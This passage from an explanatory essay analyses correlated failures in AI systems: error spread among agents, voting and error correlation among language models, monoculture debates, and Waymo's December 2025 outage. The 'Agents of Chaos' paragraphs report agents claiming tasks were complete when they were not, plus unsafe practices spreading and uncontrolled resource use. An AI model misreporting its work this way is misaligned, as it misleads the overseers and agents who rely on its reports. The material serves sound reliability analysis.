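Successful teams also contradicted themselves less, with contradictory text making up 2.3% of the text in typical successful runs and 8.1% in typical failed ones. Kim and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the agents converged on consistent reasoning. But agreement alone is weak evidence that a team is right, because the teams in which every agent relied on the outdated notice would presumably also have had few contradictions.

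*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024), a paper from the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, tested what happens when one or more agents keep making mistakes. The researchers introduced errors into agents' answers in six systems and on four kinds of task. Performance fell by 5.5% in a hierarchy, where one agent directs two others that also talk to each other, and by 10.5% and 23.7% in the two structures without a hierarchy.

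The researchers then let every agent challenge the others' answers and added an inspector that reviews and corrects messages. At best, this recovered 96.4% of the errors that faulty agents had made. The type of error may explain why this worked when reviewers failed to stop the outdated notice. A reviewer can find a mistake in a program by reading it, but can't tell from the conversation alone that a notice is out of date.

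The spreading model gives a rough idea of how good a checker has to be. If it stops a share c of the false claims that pass between agents, the adoption probability falls from β to β(1 − c), and the claim dies out if

β(1 − c)ρ < δ

A checker for five fully connected agents has to stop just over 25% of false claims with the earlier values of 0.1 for adoption and 0.3 for recovery. With the fitted values of 0.37 and 0.025, it has to stop more than 98%, because agents rarely recover on their own.

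Outside verification can raise the recovery rate. If agents compared their assumptions with contracts and purchase orders often enough to drop a false claim with probability 0.3 in each round, the checker would have to stop only about 80%. The same applies to the monthly retraining of the document reader. If a clerk compared a random sample of the new training labels with the scans and corrected 30% of the wrong ones, a loop product of 0.9 would fall to 0.63, and the multiplier from 10 to 2.7.

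### Agents with email, files and memory

In most of these experiments, the agents worked on a fixed task for a limited number of rounds. For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty researchers instead spent two weeks interacting with agents in a live laboratory environment, and some of them tried to cause failures. The agents had lasting memory, email accounts, a chat service and files, and could run commands on a computer. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes eleven cases, including unsafe practices spreading from one agent to another and uncontrolled use of computing resources by agents. Such case studies show that these failures can occur, but not how often.

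In several cases, agents reported that they had completed a task when the state of the computer showed that they had not. Other agents have little reason to doubt such a report, so an outside check has to examine the files or the account itself.

Uncontrolled resource use can follow the same arithmetic as growing errors, even if every message is correct. If two agents always answer each other, each message leads to one more, so the gain is 1 and the exchange never ends on its own. If every message to a group prompts two replies, a single message leads to 1,024 new messages in the tenth round. A fixed limit on rounds or spending stops both exchanges without measuring the gain, but it will sometimes cut off useful work.

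## Systems that share inputs, models or fallbacks

AI systems that exchange no messages can still fail together if they receive the same bad input, share a model or depend on the same people for help. Each system's separate error limit doesn't measure how often they fail together, so a company can't use these limits to calculate how much protection a second reader or a team of reviewers provides.

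### A vote among three readers

Suppose the company trains three copies of its document reader from different random starting points and uses the majority answer. Each copy errs on 1% of ordinary documents and 50% of outliers, and 2% of documents are outliers, as before. If the copies err independently on ordinary documents, the probability that at least two of them err is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.03%

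The vote gets about 3 of the 9,800 ordinary documents wrong, compared with 98 for a single copy. If the copies always err together on outliers, the vote makes the same 100 errors on outliers as a single copy. The total error rate then falls from 1.98% to 1.03%, and outliers cause 97% of the remaining errors. Adding more copies could remove only the other 3%.

The vote meets the 1.5% error limit, but its error rate now depends almost entirely on how common outliers are. It exceeds the limit once outliers make up more than 2.9% of documents. Tests on clean documents also become more misleading, because they would show about half the real error rate for a single reader but only about one thirty-fifth of it for the vote.

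Even if the copies erred independently on outliers, the majority would be wrong on half of them, because a vote is more accurate than its members only where each is right more than half the time. Independent errors would still be useful, because readers that misread a page in different ways disagree, and the company can send that page to a clerk. When all three give the same wrong answer, the company gets no warning.

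### Why separate development doesn't ensure separate errors

The company could buy its second reader from another supplier and hope that the two fail on different documents. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies an older result about software, by Eckhardt and Lee, to this kind of hope:

share of cases in which both fail = e₁ × e₂ + covariance

Here e₁ and e₂ are the two systems' error rates. The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one system tend to be hard for the other.

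Suppose 2% of documents are outliers, and two readers each misread 1% of ordinary documents and 50% of outliers, with independent errors within each group. Both readers will misread the same document in 0.98 × 0.01² + 0.02 × 0.5² = 0.51% of cases. Multiplying their overall error rates gives 0.0198² = 0.04%, about a thirteenth of the true figure. Their errors have a correlation of 0.24 even though the readers share only the documents.

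Knight and Leveson tested whether 27 programs, written by different people to the same specification, would fail independently. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Ghanem argues that AI systems have more in common than those programmers did, because they may share training data, a base model or a supplier. IEEE 1012, a standard for checking software, defines independence by technical, managerial and financial separation, but two firms can meet that definition and still license the same model.

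*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) proves, for a simplified setting, that shared training data can leave the same gap in every model. Suppose one document in a thousand is of a rare kind. The probability that a training set of 1,000 documents contains none of that kind is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If five models train on that one set, all five lack examples 37% of the time. If each trains on its own 1,000 documents, the chance that all five lack examples is 0.37⁵, or about 0.7%. One shared set of 5,000 documents gives the same 0.7%. Retraining on the same 1,000 documents with new random numbers can't supply the missing kind, though Cohen and colleagues show that it can help when the randomness of training caused the error.

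### The effective number of systems

The cost of correlation is easiest to calculate for an average of several systems' answers. If N systems have errors of equal variance, and every pair has error correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is (1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N times that of one system. A smaller number of independent systems would achieve the same reduction:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

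Ten systems with a correlation (ρ) of 0.68 count as 10/7.12, or about 1.4, independent systems. This effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is about 1.47 here, so increasing the number of systems from ten to a thousand would barely raise it.

The formula is only a rough guide to votes, and a single correlation can hide the effect of outliers. The three copies in the first example have an overall error correlation of 0.50, so they count as 1.5 systems. But their errors are independent on ordinary documents and shared on outliers. The company would need to measure the correlation on outliers separately to see that the extra copies give it no protection there.

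### How often language models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of several hundred models on two large collections of multiple-choice questions. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a question wrong. In a collection with four options per question, pairs of models drawn from a group of 71 did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. In a harder collection, where most questions had ten options, pairs from a group of 349 did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

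Voting works less well when models give the same wrong answer, because wrong answers seldom win when their votes are split over several options. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, so a buyer who chooses the best model from each supplier may get less variety than expected. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

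The same problem arises when one model judges another's work, because a judge that would have given the same wrong answer marks it as right. Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the judge's own company.

They also simulated 20 employers, each of which picked a language model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if each employer had chosen applicants independently at random. But the employers were all filling the same job, so if they had all ranked the applicants perfectly, the same 75% would have got no interviews. The 20% figure therefore doesn't show that the models made mistakes.

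In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3% on 305 multiple-choice questions. This was above the models' average of roughly 75% but below the 90.5% scored by the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If each model had been right on 75% of questions and had erred independently, a majority would have been right about 98% of the time.

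The majority vote beat 11 of the 15 models and scored almost 10 points above their average, so Manrique and colleagues go too far in concluding that voting does not help. Voting would have been a poor choice for someone who knew which model was best, but a good one otherwise. Giving weak models the same vote as strong ones also lowered the result, so correlation doesn't explain the whole gap between the vote and the best model.

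At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which the paper cites as evidence that the group "knows" the answers. But if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time. The 98.4% figure therefore doesn't show how much a better way of combining the answers could improve accuracy.

All 15 models missed five of the questions. In two of these, the right option was something like "none of the above" or "both", and Manrique and colleagues observed that models tend to choose a specific, plausible option instead. The court summons is a similar case. Other very hard questions referred to a document that the models had not received or to a recent ruling, and combining the models' answers by vote cannot supply information that all of them lack.

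### Correlated forecasts and estimates

Forecasting is another test because people often average forecasts to cancel out errors. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026), ten copies of a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, bet against each other on which of two answers to a question was true. The market was right 67.6% of the time, and a single copy was right 70.2% of the time. The difference is within the margin of error, but the market clearly brought no large gain. Accuracy also stayed flat when the number of copies rose from 5 to 40.

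Across four families of small models, the average error correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between models from different families. Using different families therefore raises the effective number of independent systems in a group of ten from 1.4 to 2.2. Giving copies different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, lowered their error correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing accuracy.

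Begin and colleagues attribute much of the correlation to preference optimisation, a stage of training that teaches a model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones. In one model with 70 billion parameters, this stage raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.75, but it also raised accuracy from 68% to 78%, so developers have reason to keep it. The test questions targeted popular misconceptions, where models that learned from similar texts are especially likely to share errors.

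In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.77. The paper says the three models are equivalent to about 1.3 independent models, but the formula gives 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), or 1.18.

High correlation is harder to interpret in forecasting than in document reading. A forecast's error is its probability minus the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Three perfect forecasters would all give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads, so they would all have the same error after every toss. Some of the 0.77 correlation therefore reflects events that nobody could have predicted. Chance can't explain all of it, since the website's human users made much more accurate forecasts than any of the models.

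In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) avoided this difficulty by asking about quantities that have a definite answer but that people can only estimate roughly. They collected 2.5 million answers from 15 models and split each error into the model's average error on that question, which all its copies share, and the random deviation of the single answer. For a typical model, the shared part accounted for 91% of the variance.

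Averaging removes only the random part of the error, not the part the copies share. Teams of 30 copies of the same model therefore reduced the error by a median of 1.7%, whereas the reduction would have been 74% to 79% if the copies had shared no error. Letting the copies debate made their answers much more alike but left the shared error almost unchanged. Teams that mixed five models of similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams of copies, but no mixed team beat a team of copies of the most accurate model. All the models had at most 72 billion parameters, so the percentages may not apply to larger models.

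The formula gives these effective numbers for the three studies:

| Systems | Error correlation | Number | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begin and colleagues, copies of one model | 0.68 | 10 | 1.4 |
| Begin and colleagues, different models | 0.40 | 10 | 2.2 |
| Spiro, different models | 0.77 | 3 | 1.18 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič, copies of one model | 0.91 | 30 | 1.1 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič, different models | 0.59 | 30 | 1.7 |

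A low correlation isn't always a good sign, because bad guesses are less correlated than good answers. When Begin and colleagues made the models' answers much more random, the correlation fell to 0.21, but accuracy was also about 8 points lower than at a normal setting. A company should therefore check that a more varied group of models also makes fewer errors.

### The dispute over monoculture

Researchers call it monoculture when models agree more than a baseline for how much they should agree. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that analysts choose this baseline and that the choice can determine the result. Nikhil Garg also co-wrote the study by Kim and colleagues.

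A reanalysis of the two collections of answers from that study used a statistical model that estimates how difficult each question is. Much of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. The two document readers from two suppliers show how this can happen. Their error correlation is 0.24 if the analyst considers only their overall accuracy, but zero if the analyst calculates it separately for ordinary documents and outliers.

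The result also depends on which models the analyst includes. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, they found hardly any excess correlation, because a question that all of these models missed looked difficult. Adding models from other companies, some of which got such questions right, revealed the shared weakness. Monoculture is thus hardest to measure when nearly all the available models are alike. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any correlation.

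This is a sound objection to claims about why models agree, but it doesn't make a vote safer. The two readers were both wrong on 0.51% of documents, whichever baseline the analyst uses, and an error limit has to include those documents. Fortuna and Bertalanič's findings fit both points. On a given question, the errors of a model's copies were practically uncorrelated around their shared average, yet averaging them helped very little.

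The right remedy depends on the cause. If a coffee stain has hidden the total, every reader will fail, and the company needs a new scan. If the readers fail because none of them trained on a certain layout, a reader with different training data could help. Shared inputs deserve particular attention because, in REPA's tests, an error in the input all agents read did far more damage than an error that reached only one.

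### When every system needs help at once

Systems with different errors can still depend on the same people. Suppose 1,000 documents arrive every hour, and the company's clerks can review 100 of them. With the detector from the earlier examples, the reader declines 65 documents an hour when 2% are outliers, and the clerks can review them all. If outliers rise to 20%, the reader declines 200 an hour and the clerks' queue grows by 100 an hour.

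After eight hours, 800 documents are waiting. Even if outliers then fall back to 2%, the clerks can process only 35 extra documents an hour, so they need about 23 working hours to clear the queue. The queue starts to grow once outliers exceed 6.7% of documents, because the reader then declines more than 100 an hour.

The company might accept the reader's own answers for the 100 documents that the clerks can't review. About 40 of these answers would be wrong. Adding the 28 errors among the documents that the reader didn't decline gives a total error rate of 6.8%, even if the clerks make no mistakes. With enough clerks, the rate would be 2.8%. The detector would work as it did in testing, and the extra errors would come entirely from the shortage of clerks.

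Suppose ten companies share one larger team of clerks who can review 1,000 documents an hour. Each company usually sends 65 documents an hour but sends 200 during a surge, and each has a surge in 2% of hours. The team can handle two surges at once but not three. If surges are independent, three or more coincide in fewer than one hour in 1,000, whereas ten separate teams would each be overloaded in 2% of hours. But if a new tax form confuses all ten readers on the same day, the team receives 2,000 documents an hour, twice what it can review, and every company is affected at once. Planners who estimate the necessary staff from ordinary weeks will miss this risk.

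### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo programs its driverless taxis there to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a car may also ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but the outage caused "a concentrated spike" in requests. The company confirms that the requests piled up and that slow replies added to the congestion in some cases.

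*Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (Cyprus Mail, 2026), a Reuters report, describes cars stuck at junctions with their hazard lights on. *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials later cited company data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. Dividing this number by 7,000 would not give a failure rate, because a car that waited and then crossed could appear in both counts, and some cars may have stopped elsewhere.

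The stopped cars also delayed emergency crews. SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, reports that at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services and that one ambulance lost 40 minutes. Waymo has a hotline that emergency crews can call when a car is in the way. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and in at least one case crews waited 53 minutes for an answer, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. At a city hearing, Waymo attributed the slow hotline to the same surge in requests from its cars, so the surge slowed both the cars and the hotline meant to help when they failed.

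Some of the stranded cars also blocked one another. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that staff may have to free particular cars before others can move. That is difficult if the company treats each car as an independent case. Slow help can also create more work, since a car that waits too long may strand the one behind it.

At 5:46 p.m., the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that one of its cars was keeping a fire engine from reaching an active fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Waymo paused the service at 6 p.m. and resumed it a day later.

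Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Each car did roughly what its designers intended, which was to stop and ask for help when unsure. That is a reasonable fallback for one car, but it relies on somebody being free to answer. Waymo blames the citywide gridlock mainly on the outage itself, and dark traffic lights would have caused long delays even without driverless cars.

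### Measured diversity, spare capacity and local defaults

A company that wants a second system to catch the first one's errors should measure whether it does. Ghanem proposes a coincident-failure ratio, which divides the rate at which the second system misses the first one's errors by the rate at which it misses errors from elsewhere. A ratio of 1 indicates independent failures. Suppose the second reader overlooks 40% of the first reader's real misreadings but only 10% of misreadings that clerks have planted. The ratio is 4, so the second reader is much less useful than its test on planted errors suggests. The company should calculate the ratio separately for photographs, stained pages and other known outliers, because ordinary documents would otherwise dominate the result.

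Checks of a different kind, such as adding up an invoice's lines or comparing its total with the purchase order, often add more diversity than another language model because they don't share neural networks' error patterns. But each check covers only a narrow class of errors.

If the company does find two readers with independent errors, it can set the system to answer only when they agree. Suppose every document belongs to one of the four types and wrong answers are spread evenly over the other three. With 2% outliers, the readers would then disagree on 33 of 1,000 documents and give the same wrong answer on fewer than two, which is a much better result than the vote's. Even with this better detection of errors, 20% outliers would lead to 149 disagreements an hour, which is again more than the clerks can review.

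If 20% of documents were outliers, the company would need enough clerks to handle 200 documents an hour, and two-thirds of that capacity would normally be idle. It could instead train other employees to help during a surge. It could also slow the intake to 500 documents an hour, so that the reader would decline only the 100 that the clerks can handle. Waymo limited its intake more drastically when it paused its service.

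Operators can easily underestimate how much spare capacity a growing fleet needs. If each of 1,000 cars has an independent 1% chance of requesting help in a given minute, about 10 will do so, give or take 3. With 10,000 cars, the figure is about 100, give or take 10, so the larger fleet needs proportionally fewer spare staff. But if a power cut makes 30% of the cars request help at once, the first fleet produces 300 requests and the second 3,000, so spare staff must grow in proportion to the fleet. Waymo says it introduced its confirmation checks early on and is now adapting them to its present scale. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the American road safety regulator, told Cyprus Mail that the government should require backup capacity for remote operations. She and Koopman want additional permit requirements for fleets above a certain size.

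The remaining option is a local default, an action that a system can safely take without waiting for an answer. Waymo is giving its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively, which should reduce requests when staff are busiest. The change carries a risk, because the company introduced the checks out of caution and some of them may have prevented mistakes. For the document company, a suitable default is to leave a declined invoice unpaid, tell the supplier that the invoice is in the queue, and put those with the nearest deadlines first.

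A local default removes the dependence on shared staff, but every copy of the system still applies the same rule. If the rule for dark traffic lights is wrong at a flooded junction, every car that arrives there may make the same mistake. Pulling over is safe for one car on a quiet street, but a hundred cars pulling over in the same few streets could block a fire engine. Engineers therefore have to test the default with the whole fleet using it at once.
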